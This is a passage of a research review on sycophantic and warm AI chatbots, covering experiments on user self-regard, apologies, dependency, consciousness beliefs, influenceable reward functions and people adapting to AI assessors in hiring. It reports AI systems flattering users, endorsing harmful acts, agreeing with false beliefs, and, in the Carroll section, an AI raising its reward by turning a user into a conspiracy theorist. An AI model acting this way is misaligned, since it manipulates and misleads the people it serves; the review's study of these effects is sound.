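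The researchers preregistered four main outcomes for the three-week experiment, and only the preference for AI advice differed reliably between the sycophantic and neutral groups. Satisfaction was an exploratory measure, but they had preregistered it too, and the result held after a correction for multiple comparisons. I expect a repeat of the experiment to find a difference in the same direction, but it could easily be half the size.

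Ibrahim and colleagues respond to the criticism that the effects were small by pointing out that hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so even a slight effect on each could matter. They also found no sign that the effects were confined to people with few friends or to those who already trusted AI. Both points are fair, and three weeks is short compared with years of use. But the experiment found only a small change in how people rated human company. Nobody asked the participants whether they had come to care less about what their friends thought of them, so it remains a guess that the change might lead to this. A direct test would measure how much a friend's compliment pleases people before and after several months with a sycophantic AI.

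### Who chooses to be affirmed

Some people might avoid these effects by choosing a less agreeable chatbot. In the last of the five experiments, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three versions, without knowing which was which, and picked the one they most wanted to continue with. They chose the sycophantic version 54.6 per cent of the time, when a third would be expected by chance. People who picked it were more likely than those who picked another version to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it had given the most useful advice.

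Throughout the three-week experiment, participants rated the sycophantic AI as more understanding and more helpful than the neutral one, whereas users of OpenAI's flattering update soon complained. Participants may have kept rating the sycophantic AI higher because they saw only their own conversations.

A large minority, 45.4 per cent, wanted to keep talking to an AI that had not affirmed them, and those who chose the challenging version tended to say its advice was the most objective. These people may resemble Ruth when she wants to know what is wrong with a draft. The experiment didn't include a friend as a fourth option, so it shows what people like in an AI but not whether they would rather have had approval from a person.

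### Feeling above average

In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week experiment, affirmation from an AI did not improve people's opinion of themselves, as it might be expected to do if it works like esteem. People in the sycophantic group rated themselves no more favourably against the average person than those in the neutral group did (*d* = 0.06). The groups differed slightly when people compared themselves with specific people in their lives (*d* = 0.11), but this could well be chance. The difference is worth checking in a larger sample because someone who feels superior to her friends may value their admiration less.

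Shorter experiments found a clearer effect. For *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) had 3,285 people discuss politics with chatbots. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the experiments. In the first, 1,083 people talked to GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a version told to validate their views, and another with a version told to question them. A third group discussed gun control with GPT-4o without either instruction, and a control group chatted about owning cats and dogs. Later experiments added abortion, immigration and healthcare, and newer models from three companies.

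According to Futurism's *Evidence Grows That AI Chatbots Are Dunning-Kruger Machines*, the sycophantic chatbots raised people's belief that they were better than average on several desirable traits, including intelligence, morality, kindness and insight. People who had talked to the disagreeable chatbots rated themselves lower on such traits. So discussing gun control with a chatbot could change how kind people thought they were, which is odd unless agreement and disagreement feel like judgments of the whole person.

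*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that in the first experiment the sycophantic chatbot also made people's political attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.04 points. The unprompted GPT-4o did not make attitudes reliably more extreme. When Rathje and colleagues separated validation from one-sided facts, they found that the facts hardened people's opinions, while validation made the conversation enjoyable but seems not to have been especially persuasive.

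The two teams' findings on self-views could differ for several reasons. Rathje and colleagues studied brief conversations, and a lift in self-regard may not last until a survey at the end of three weeks. Affirming people's politics may also improve their self-image more than affirming their choices in personal dilemmas. Someone who hears that her view of healthcare is sound can conclude that she is well informed, but hearing that it is fine to skip sleep gives her no reason to think she is intelligent. Ibrahim and colleagues also compared affirmation with neutral discussion of the same kinds of problem, so any boost from a courteous conversation about oneself would have appeared in both groups and cancelled out.

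### Refusing to apologise

The strongest evidence that AI approval changes how people treat one another comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took disputes from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who behaved badly. In 1,605 cases, a participant imagined being someone the forum had judged in the wrong, then read a reply that either affirmed or criticised that person's actions. Another 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with an AI that either affirmed or criticised what they had done.

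| | Imagined quarrel, first version | Imagined quarrel, second version | Real quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | 62% higher | 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to make amends | 28% lower | 21% lower | 10% lower |

For real quarrels, people who received affirmation differed from those who received criticism by about one point on a seven-point scale for being right and half a point for making amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75 per cent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received affirmation.

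These effects are much larger than the ones Ibrahim and colleagues found, probably in large part because the two studies used different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group. They tried neutral replies, but people often took them as tacit approval. Some of the gap between 50 and 75 per cent may therefore have arisen because criticism made people more willing to apologise, rather than because affirmation made them less willing. Ibrahim and colleagues had a neutral AI and found no increase in blame after one conversation, though blaming someone is different from refusing to apologise to them.

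In the second version of the imagined quarrel, Cheng and colleagues labeled the reply as written by a person for some of the 801 participants and by an AI for others. Those told it came from a person trusted the writer's integrity more, by about 1.1 points out of 7, thought the reply was better and were more willing to go back for advice. But the label made no reliable difference to how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends.

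This separates how much people value approval from how well it convinces them, which experiments on sympathy tend to treat as the same thing. People valued approval more when they thought it came from a person, as the fixed-audience view predicts, but an AI's approval was about as good at convincing them that they had done nothing wrong. Suppose Ruth missed her friend's birthday dinner to finish a story, and a chatbot tells her that creative work requires sacrifices. She may find this much less comforting than hearing it from another writer, but still decide not to apologise to her friend.

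Ruth may also not notice that the chatbot flattered her. According to Stanford University (2026), the chatbots seldom told people outright that they were right, and tended to phrase their approval in neutral, academic language. When one user asked about having pretended to be unemployed for two years to deceive a girlfriend, the reply began, "Your actions, while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire". Cheng and colleagues report that participants often called the sycophantic AI objective, fair or honest. Rathje's participants likewise saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. Ruth wouldn't think a friend who always takes her side is objective, because she knows the friend is fond of her.

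### In defence of awkward conversations

Would it be a loss if, over some years, people came to care less about their friends' approval because an AI's was easier to get?

Anat Perry, who worked on Rubin's experiments on empathy, thinks people should value social friction, the disagreement and discomfort that come from dealing with someone who sees things differently. Her commentary on Cheng's experiments, *In defense of social friction* (2026), appeared in the same issue of *Science*. Myra Cheng similarly told Stanford University that friction can be productive and that AI makes it easy to avoid. Ruth's friend tells her that she is hurt about the dinner. The conversation is unpleasant, but Ruth learns from it what the dinner meant, and she will probably go next year.

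Brennan and Pettit's "intangible hand" extends this argument from two friends to a whole community, since esteem can encourage good conduct only while people want one another's good opinion. Someone who refuses to help a friend move house, and then hears from a chatbot that boundaries are healthy, gets some approval without earning it. Ibrahim and colleagues found that their sycophantic AI gave more self-focused and less prosocial advice than the other versions, and that people who received this advice intended more strongly to act on it. The friend who needed help also loses out, although he never agreed to the chatbot's involvement and may not know about it.

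Cheng's participants became more willing to apologise after a machine criticised them, which weakens this defence. If friction is valuable because it makes people reconsider, an AI could supply it too. Perry accepts that AI systems could in principle serve people's long-term development or broader social goals. But she doubts whether companies will build them that way, since such aims "do not naturally align with engagement-driven metrics", as quoted in Neuroscience News. Cheng's figures support her doubt, because people were 13 per cent more inclined to return to the AI that had affirmed them.

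A friend who criticises Ruth also has knowledge and leverage that an AI lacks. The friend may have met the other people involved, and can remember that Ruth missed last year's dinner as well. If Ruth ignores the criticism, the friend can stop inviting her. Ruth can close an AI that criticises her, so it has to persuade her by argument alone. That protects Ruth from pressure by an unreasonable friend, but it also makes fair criticism easier to ignore when Ruth is the unreasonable one.

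### When the peers are wrong

Peers often admire the wrong things, contrary to what the defence of peer esteem assumes. A boy may torment a classmate because his friends find it funny. He might even dislike doing it, but he wants their approval and cruelty earns it. A young woman in a strict religious community may hide her doubts for years because everyone whose respect she wants would withdraw it. The boy might stop, and the woman might voice her doubts, if they depended less on the people around them.

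An outside source of approval could reduce that dependence, and some ChatGPT users describe its validation this way. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online discussions, quotes one person who had supported people with severe depression and trauma and who called such validation "healing for the wounds in someone's identity". A person whose family has told her for twenty years that she is worthless has no reason to defer to their judgement, and a chatbot may be the first to contradict it.

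I find this the best argument that displacement could sometimes be good, but it is a poor argument for sycophancy. An AI that approves of nearly everyone will free people from the influence of good peers as readily as bad ones. It would encourage the young woman to speak, but it would also tell the boy that his friends are right and it was only a joke. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models statements describing harmful acts, including deception and forgery. Among replies that took a position, 47 per cent endorsed the act. Newer systems have since replaced GPT-4o and other models in the study, so the rate today may be different.

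The boy needs a judge who doesn't share his friends' taste for cruelty. Smith thought people could find one by imagining how an impartial spectator would see their conduct. A well-designed chatbot might help by describing how the classmate would have experienced the joke. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to consider the other person's perspective.

Even an AI that does not flatter may not help nonconformists. Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026) mentions an argument by the *Financial Times*'s data editor that AI tends to push users towards mainstream consensus and expert judgement. If so, it would help the boy, since most people outside his group disapprove of bullying. It would help the young woman only if her doubts were respectable elsewhere. Someone with a correct but unpopular idea would face pressure to conform to a much larger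 group instead of a small one.

In a sympathetic conversation, it is also easy to overlook what a person loses by leaving a group. Users in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* worried that constant validation makes people feel justified in cutting others off. Some of the people cut off will have been cruel, but some will be friends who complained about a missed dinner. In both cases the chatbot hears only the user's side, usually on the evening of the quarrel.

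## Four weeks with relationship-seeking AI: liking falls, wanting grows

Ibrahim and colleagues found that people still rated a sycophantic AI highly after three weeks. But people also go back to things they no longer much enjoy, such as slot machines and news feeds. In such cases wanting outlasts liking, though the two usually rise and fall together. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether wanting and liking diverge when people talk every weekday to an AI that behaves like a friend.

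### An adjustable dose of friendliness

The researchers needed several versions of one chatbot that differed only in how friendly they were. They started with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters. The model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which pass through a series of layers. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations at one layer to shift the model's replies in a particular direction. They replace the activations *h* with *h* + λ*v*, where *v* is the steering vector and λ is its strength.

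Kirk and colleagues found the vector *v* using about 16,000 pairs of replies, one friendly and one distant. The friendly replies included jokes, claims of feelings and personal experiences, and signs of interest in the user. The researchers adjusted *v* until adding it made the friendly replies more likely and subtracting it made the distant ones more likely. They then set its strength, λ, to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, where the versions above zero were warm and those below zero were cold.

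The researchers steered the model rather than instructing it to be warm or cold, because a user can undo an instruction by asking for a different manner. In one test, simulated users did this halfway through a conversation. The instructed models shifted by about four points on a ten-point friendliness scale, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

For the main trial, the researchers recruited 2,028 British adults, matched to the census in age, gender and ethnicity. Each talked to one version of the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned the version, the topic (personal matters or British policy), and whether the AI remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

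The trial studied companionship and didn't measure whether participants felt admired, but the warm versions probably gave more approval too. On a standard test of sycophancy, the model's score rose from 37 per cent at a strength of −1.5 to 89 per cent at 1.5, a slightly wider range than participants encountered. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) describes a similar result for five other models, which were about 40 per cent more likely to agree with users' false beliefs after researchers retrained them to sound warmer. Participants who talked to a warm version therefore got both friendliness and agreement, and the trial can't separate their effects.

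### The warm versions lose most of their lead

After each conversation, participants rated the AI from 0 to 100 on how engaging, likeable and helpful it was. In the first session, the warm versions scored 11 points higher on engagement than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the lead had shrunk to 4 points.

Engagement ratings fell by 0.17 points per session for the warm versions and rose by 0.19 for the cold ones, so the rise accounted for a little over half of the narrowing between them. After a month of talking to a warm version, people were only slightly less engaged than at the start.

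Helpfulness ratings did not differ reliably between the warm and cold versions, and this did not change over the month. The decline was limited to how much people enjoyed the conversation.

Engagement was highest when the AI's warmth was set to a strength of 0.5 and lower at 1, where the AI displayed a lot of emotion and claimed experiences it could not have had. Its replies were still coherent at 1, so people were probably reacting to its manner. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel when a robot looks almost human.

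### Sadder to say goodbye

Each week, participants rated how far they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", which was the main measure of wanting. People with a warm version scored 6 points higher out of 100 than people with a cold one. Sadness rose in every group over the month, while participants' feeling that the AI understood them declined. Both changes were faster with warmer versions.

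Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the AI. They were also about to lose a paid daily activity, and 93 per cent said they had enjoyed the study. Losing that activity could explain why sadness rose in every group, but not why it was higher with warm versions, since the researchers paid everyone on the same terms.

Participants also rated how likely they were to seek companionship from an AI in future. After four weeks, those with a warm version scored 5.83 points higher than those with a cold one, adjusting for their answers before the trial. Discussing personal matters rather than policy raised the score by 7.5 points. Sadness, engagement and the intention to seek AI companionship all peaked with moderately warm versions. The models people already use are about this warm. When Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models on the same scale, the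 median model released in 2025 had a strength of about 0.28.

These results all rely on what people said about themselves, but the trial also tested behaviour. At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and that they could say goodbye to their AI or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took time and earned nothing extra, yet 44 per cent did it. The rate was highest for moderately warm versions, but it was also high for the coldest one, so warm and cold versions did not differ reliably on average. Some people may also say goodbye out of good manners or curiosity. The test therefore gives less support than the questionnaires to the claim that warmth makes people want an AI more.

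A single conversation with a warm version had no reliable effect on people's intentions a month later. Repeated conversations may have created the wish for more, but this comparison cannot establish that because the two groups differed in other ways. People were not randomly assigned between the studies, and they answered at different times. Those in the longer trial answered just after their last conversation, whereas those in the shorter one had not spoken to the AI for a month. One conversation might have had an effect that faded during that month, and the effect of twenty might have faded after a month too.

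### One more person in 23

Average liking could fall while average wanting rose even if no single person showed both changes. For example, half the participants might come to like the AI less and the other half might come to want it more. Kirk and colleagues therefore estimated each person's trends in liking and wanting, and grouped people by whether each trend went up or down.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
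|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

Among all participants in the trial, including those with cold versions of the AI, 23 per cent came to want the AI more while liking it less. The researchers describe these people as showing signs of dependency. The figure counts anyone whose wanting rose and liking fell, however slightly, though the researchers checked separately how much the size of the trends mattered.

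The 23 per cent of people who came to like the AI less but want it more is a smaller share than chance alone would predict. Liking fell for about 41 per cent of people and wanting rose for about 68 per cent, so if the two trends were unrelated, about 28 per cent (0.41 × 0.68) would have shown both. Liking and wanting therefore still tended to move together, and most people who came to want the AI more also came to like it more.

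Comparing the versions gives better evidence. Kirk and colleagues report that for every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, one additional person showed the dependency pattern. (The match with the 23 per cent is a coincidence.) That is a difference of about 4.3 percentage points, which, combined with their reported odds ratio of 1.28, implies rates of roughly 21 per cent with cold versions and 25 per cent with warm ones. So in a group of 23 people, about five would show the pattern with a cold version and about six with a warm one, though nobody could tell which of the six was the additional person.

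The evidence for that difference is not strong. The researchers tested only for an increase, and the result (*p* = 0.025) would have been borderline if they had tested for a difference in either direction. A warm AI and personal topics, the combination closest to a companion app, had a larger effect. It produced one more case for every 11 people than a cold AI and political topics did (*p* = 0.002).

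"Dependency" may also be too strong a word. In a talk, *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen (2025) of the UK AI Security Institute described such findings as "addiction-like patterns". But *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of chatbots and robots that found no convincing evidence of a distinct behavioural addiction. By the definition used there, problematic use means losing control of a habit, letting it crowd out other priorities or continuing despite real harm. Feeling sadder about a chatbot that has also become slightly duller meets none of these conditions. Kirk and colleagues also point out that larger doses usually make addiction worse, whereas the warmest version of their AI put people off.

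### Four weeks without a gain in health

People can also grow more attached to a friendship as it becomes less exciting, and this isn't usually called dependency if the friendship is good for them. The researchers therefore measured depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general well-being before and after the month, and combined the answers into scores for emotional and social health.

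Warm and cold versions affected emotional health equally, to within about 0.05 standard deviations. The difference in social health was 0.04 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Warm versions put people in a slightly better mood just after a conversation, but this advantage shrank over the month.

People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy (0.06 standard deviations). They were no worse off than people who had only one session, while the policy debaters were better off. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that people who talked about their feelings missed a benefit rather than suffered harm. This reading is cautious, but it again relies on comparing groups that were not randomly assigned. It is also unclear why debating policy with a chatbot would improve emotional health, unless it distracts people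 from their own problems.

In the large French trial by Fréget and colleagues, daily conversations with AI left people lonelier. Finding no difference between warm and cold versions is consistent with that result, because both versions could do the same harm.

### More willing to believe that AI is conscious

By the end of the month, people with warm versions saw their AI as more of a friend, by 14 points on a 100-point scale from tool to friend, though the average answer was still nearer to "tool". They also thought AI systems in general seemed more conscious, by 11 points.

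The researchers also asked whether AI assistants really are conscious, not only whether they seem so. Four other questions covered whether AI assistants have emotions, are aware that they exist, feel pleased when thanked and feel hurt when insulted. On these five questions together, people who used warm versions scored 4.93 points higher than those who used cold ones. Most participants still thought that AI was not conscious, and so do most experts, according to *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026). Warm AI therefore moved people slightly away from expert opinion without giving them new evidence, since the warm and cold versions were the same model with different numbers added.

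A month after a single session, the difference was only 0.88 points and could be due to chance. Kirk and colleagues take this to mean that people need repeated conversations before they generalise from one AI to all of them. The difference in timing makes that interpretation uncertain too.

The trial helps interpret a correlation from an earlier survey. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* reports that people who used social AI more often attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT, while general use of chatbots showed no such link. People who already believe in conscious machines may be more drawn to companion apps. But the trial randomly assigned people to warm or cold versions, so friendly AI must also cause some of the belief.

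This matters for the shifting-audience view because someone who thinks an AI can feel pleased or insulted has gone some way towards thinking it can admire them. Peters and colleagues also found tentative signs that people attend more closely to verdicts from an AI they regard as conscious. But people can attribute a mind to an AI without valuing its judgement. Ruth might come to believe that her chatbot sincerely loves her story and still think it has poor taste. In the earlier survey, heavier users of social AI attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT but were less inclined to take advice.

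### A discovery, a habit or a new preference

Participants who used warm versions of the AI said they were more likely to seek AI companionship in future. They may have discovered something they would have liked all along. In that case, they still want the same thing, such as company or someone to talk to, and have only learned of another way to get it.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for learning. The researchers asked people whether they would rather describe an emotional experience to a human or to an AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute conversation. People rated the AI's support above the human's only if they had chosen the AI. Yet talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, even if they had originally asked for a human. Before the conversation, participants had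 on average expected less emotional support from an AI than from a person (*d* = 0.43), so some may have found it better than they expected.

Shi and colleagues also analysed a 28-day study of 981 people, conducted with OpenAI. Daily conversations shifted people's preferences from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. They call such choices path-dependent because what people choose next depends on what they happened to get before. Someone who tries a chatbot at midnight because no friend is awake may be a little more likely to start with the chatbot next time.

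Learning does not explain all of Kirk and colleagues' results. People usually learn quickly whether they enjoy something, and over the month participants learned that the warm versions were less engaging than they had first seemed. That should have made participants less keen to continue.

Habit would explain this better, because a routine can continue after the pleasure has gone. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for more than a year. Their self-rated dependence on AI rose from 6.01 to 6.87, while their stated motivation to use it fell and both their good and bad feelings about it weakened. The study had no comparison group, and AI became more common in everyday life during that time, so people may have depended on it more because their work required it.

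A habit may also end when circumstances change. In interviews for *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026), one person described companions that began with a request for a cookie recipe and "snowballed". Another now only occasionally checked on "a little zoo that lives in my computer". A third used a therapeutic chatbot every day for six months to make sense of social situations, then stopped because they no longer needed it. Most Replika users in Guingrich and Graziano's trial also stopped using the app soon after the trial ended.

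A changed preference would be more durable. Someone whose preference had changed would still choose the AI after the routine ended, even with a willing friend available and a realistic idea of what each could offer. Kirk and colleagues did not offer participants a friend as an alternative, and the longer trial's measurements ended with the conversations. So their results are evidence that exposure changes what people say they will seek, but not that it changes whether they would choose an AI over a willing friend. Offering the same people that choice six months later would do much to settle the question.

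### When the grapes are out of reach

Even a lasting preference may not deserve much weight, depending on how it formed. In Elster's *Sour grapes* (1982), the fox cannot reach the grapes, so he decides that they are sour and would say he loses nothing by going without them. Elster calls a preference adaptive if people form it by adjusting what they want to what they can get. He asks why a theory of justice should try to satisfy wants that people's lack of options has already shaped. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* adds that, for Elster, the fox does this unknowingly, to escape the discomfort of wanting something out of reach.

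Suppose Ruth's writing group breaks up and she can't find another. After a few months with the chatbot, she says she never cared much for the group's opinion anyway. A survey would record her as a satisfied user with no unmet wish for human esteem, and the fixed-audience view would seem wrong about her. But if the group got back together and she hurried to the first meeting, that would show she had wanted human esteem all along.

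People can adjust to their circumstances without deceiving themselves. A runner with a bad knee who takes up swimming may come to prefer it for good reasons. Whether Ruth is deceiving herself depends partly on what she would think if she understood how her preference had formed. She might say the chatbot had shown her how little she needed praise, or she might realise she had been consoling herself.

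Elster's account doesn't explain why the warm versions made people want more AI companionship. Participants still had their friends, so nothing had been put out of reach for them to stop wanting. The account fits the cold versions better. People assigned to a cold AI could not exchange it for a warmer one, and over the month they came to find it more engaging. They may have adjusted their preferences to what was available, or they may equally have got used to its style and begun to appreciate focused replies.

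### Training an AI on preferences it can change

The fox's preferences changed because the branch was high, and nobody stood to gain from the change. But a developer may train an AI to score well on people's preferences, and the AI's behaviour can change those preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what can go wrong.

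Standard methods use a single reward function, a rule that scores each of the AI's actions by what people want. Carroll and colleagues make the rule depend on the person's state of mind, θ, which the AI's actions can change. The same action can then score badly under the person's current state of mind but well after that state changes.

In their example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them, so he scores the first one at −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one at +100. The total is zero after two steps and 100 after three. If leaving Bob alone scores zero, an AI that maximises the total over three or more steps will convert him. It can do this without intending to manipulate him, because making Bob easier to please raises the total.

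Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to avoid this by choosing more carefully which of Bob's preferences to count, and they find a flaw in each. Five of the eight apply easily to Ruth. She might want blunt criticism from her chatbot in January but, after months of compliments, want only encouragement by June.

| Whose preferences the developer counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Ruth's at each moment | Training rewards the AI for making her easier to please |
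| Ruth's in January | The AI holds her to an old wish, even if she has good reasons to change it |
| Ruth's in June | Any influence is acceptable if she is pleased at the end |
| Those Ruth would have had without the AI | The AI cannot help her improve on them |
| Those of every Ruth she might become, all of whom must prefer the AI's behaviour to its doing nothing | Doing nothing may be the only behaviour that qualifies |

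Carroll and colleagues think ordinary chatbot training resembles the June row, because raters judge a reply after reading it, when flattery may already have swayed them.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly construct their preferences through interaction, so their satisfaction alone cannot show whether a system respected what they wanted or shaped it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) looks at whole populations rather than one user, where an AI that sticks closely to people's past preferences falls behind as their values change. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) studied people whose answers to moral questions changed over time and found that some had started to consider fewer factors. A developer should probably not treat that kind of change like a considered change of mind.

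The researchers in Kirk and colleagues' trial fixed each version's warmth in advance, so the trial does not show an AI learning to change people's preferences. Unlike Bob, who ends up delighted, the participants became slightly harder to please but still wanted the AI more. How a developer would judge the warm AI depends on what it measures. Ratings from a first conversation strongly favour the warm AI, but ratings from the twentieth favour it much less. If the developer counted return visits, the warm AI might look better over the weeks, assuming people acted on their stated intentions.

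In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk and Summerfield propose that developers balance users' immediate well-being against their long-term autonomy and their relationships with other people. Ruth's chatbot might do this by asking her every few months whether she still wants the kind of feedback she asked for in January, and telling her how much its praise has increased since then.

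## Being judged by an AI in hiring, paid work and school

Ruth can ignore her chatbot's opinion of a story more easily than she can ignore an AI evaluator that decides whether she gets a job interview, a bonus or a university place. When approval brings a reward, people have reason to seek it even if they don't care what the judge thinks of them. Suppose Ruth applies to work at a library and learns that an AI will read her application. She expects it to favor methodical planning, so she writes that she plans methodically and leaves out her knack for calming angry visitors. This is strategic compliance, which means giving judges what one thinks they want in order to get a reward. An observer may be unable to tell it apart from a wish for the AI's esteem.

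### What applicants think an AI rewards

*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports twelve studies of people in Ruth's position, with a total of 13,342 participants. The studies mainly measured how much people described themselves as analytical (working things out logically) rather than intuitive (going by what feels right).

In the first of the main studies, 513 people imagined applying to an invented college. The researchers told them that either an AI or a person would assess how they approached a task, but didn't say what the task was. Those who expected an AI said they would approach it more analytically (6.00 against 5.59 on a seven-point scale, *d* = 0.44) and less intuitively (4.20 against 4.82, *d* = 0.43). The effect was somewhat smaller in a representative sample of 1,166 Americans (*d* = 0.30). In that sample it was stronger among younger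 people, but this may be chance because the researchers tested more than a dozen such differences. People's knowledge of AI and their attitudes to it made no reliable difference.

Claiming to be logical in an imaginary application has no consequences, so the researchers also used a real one. They told 1,789 online workers that a ranking task would decide who joined a research pool, and that either an algorithm or a person would assess it. The workers ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, from most to least like themselves. The ranks of the four analytical attributes add up to 10 if they fill the top four places, 26 if they fill the bottom four, and 18 if the two kinds are evenly mixed. The median total was 18 for a human assessor and 16 for an algorithm, a difference the same as moving one analytical attribute up two places. The effect is equivalent to a *d* of about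 0.2.

People's beliefs about AI and human assessors differed much more than their behaviour did. Participants in the college study rated how strongly their assessor would emphasise analytical qualities, and the average rating was 5.79 for the AI and 4.19 for the human (*d* = 1.23). This belief statistically accounted for roughly three-quarters of the difference in how analytically people said they would work.

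The researchers tested whether the belief caused the behaviour by trying to change the belief. In one experiment with 2,321 people, some had to write down why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong before they did the ranking task. They then presented themselves as no more analytical than people with a human assessor. In another experiment with 2,370 people, the researchers told some participants that it was a "misjudgment" to think an algorithm could not deal with emotions, and asked them for a reason why it might focus on emotions. These participants presented themselves as less analytical than those with a human assessor, which reversed the original effect.

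The extra writing put people off in the first of these experiments, where 196 people given the task dropped out, compared with 27 and 28 in the other two groups. Those who stayed may have been unusually willing to follow a hint. The second experiment also came close to telling people what to emphasise. But people who take such a hint are behaving as the researchers proposed, by aiming at whatever they think the judge will reward.

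Researchers surveyed 1,421 real applicants who had played a recruitment company's assessment games. The more strongly applicants suspected that an algorithm was assessing them, the more they said they had adapted their behavior, though the correlation was only 0.12. According to Rotterdam School of Management (2025), the company's software didn't use AI at all, so any applicants who adapted for an AI were mistaken about what was assessing them.

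Sounding logical may be the wrong tactic where an AI does read applications. Language models tend to favour text they generated themselves. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) warns that this could give an unearned advantage to applicants who write their CVs with the same model the employer uses.

### Who would get the job

In another study by Goergen and colleagues, 1,138 people described themselves twice, at least four days apart. In the first round, people who expected no assessment averaged 5.42 out of 7 for analytical thinking, those who expected a human assessor averaged 5.60, and those who expected an AI averaged 5.85. So people also adjusted their answers for a human, but less than half as much as for an AI. Those who expected an AI in one round and a human in the other averaged 6.00 for the AI and 5.52 for the human, and the order made no reliable difference.

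The researchers then imagined an employer who hires anyone scoring above 6. With that threshold, 27 per cent of participants would get the job only if an AI assessed them. Other thresholds produced similar patterns. The figure is probably too high for most real jobs, because few employers would base a decision on one self-rating. People's answers also vary from week to week, so some of the 27 per cent might have moved across the threshold even if the assessor had been the same both times.

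Many employers tell applicants that an AI does the early screening but a human makes the final decision. In a study of 2,330 people, this arrangement weakened the effect of being judged by an AI. The median rank total was 18 with an AI alone, 19 with both and 20 with a human alone.

None of this proves that AI assessment leads to worse hiring. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes a field experiment by Jabarian and Henkel at a firm that received 70,884 applications. Applicants interviewed by an AI were more likely than those interviewed by a person to receive an offer, start work and stay for the first part of the job. Human recruiters made the decisions, so any applicants who were performing for the AI also had to convince a person.

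In *Better Together*, Aka and Palikot (2025) tested AI interviews in two experiments on a recruitment platform. When recruiters had information from an AI interview, the candidates they shortlisted passed a later human interview more often than candidates shortlisted from CVs alone. The differences were 17.5 and 20 percentage points, with wide margins of error. But 75 per cent of the candidates invited to the AI interview did not complete it. Whether they did seemed to depend more on how much they wanted a job than on how well they were likely to do. This is consistent with people performing for an AI only when they need what it can give them, though an extra interview with a human might also have put many of them off.

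### Captions for ChatGPT or for a graduate student

In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) studied whether the judge also affects how people do paid work that takes longer than changing a self-description. In November 2024, they asked 208 Americans to write captions of 150 to 400 characters for 20 pictures of daily life, such as a street vendor squeezing oranges. They told 105 of them that ChatGPT would score the captions and 103 that a graduate student would. The criteria for both groups were interest, effort and accuracy. Everyone earned $8, plus $1 for each caption that ranked in the top 30 per cent for its picture.

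Cost gives employers an obvious reason to prefer the AI judge. Grading every caption with ChatGPT cost $11.67, not counting the day spent writing the program. Three graduate students did the same job for $6,480, taking an average of 54 hours each.

| | Expected a human judge | Expected ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 229 characters | 251 characters |
| Average time per caption | 94 seconds | 85 seconds |
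| Captions with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| ChatGPT's average grade, out of 9 | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Graduate students' average grade, out of 9 | 4.97 | 5.07 |

ChatGPT and the graduate students each graded all the captions, regardless of which judge the writer had expected. ChatGPT gave lower grades to captions written for ChatGPT, while the graduate students gave them slightly higher grades. Length explains the disagreement, because the graduate students gave about one extra point per 100 characters. The captions written for ChatGPT were 22 characters longer, so the students should have graded them about 0.22 points higher, but the difference was only 0.10. At the same length, captions written for ChatGPT scored lower by 12 to 21 per cent of a standard deviation, depending on who graded them and how.

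That comparison is fair for judging the quality of each sentence, but less fair for an employer who just wants good captions. People who expected ChatGPT to judge them chose to write more, and the graduate students liked the result, so an employer who trusted human graders would have had no reason to complain about the AI judge.

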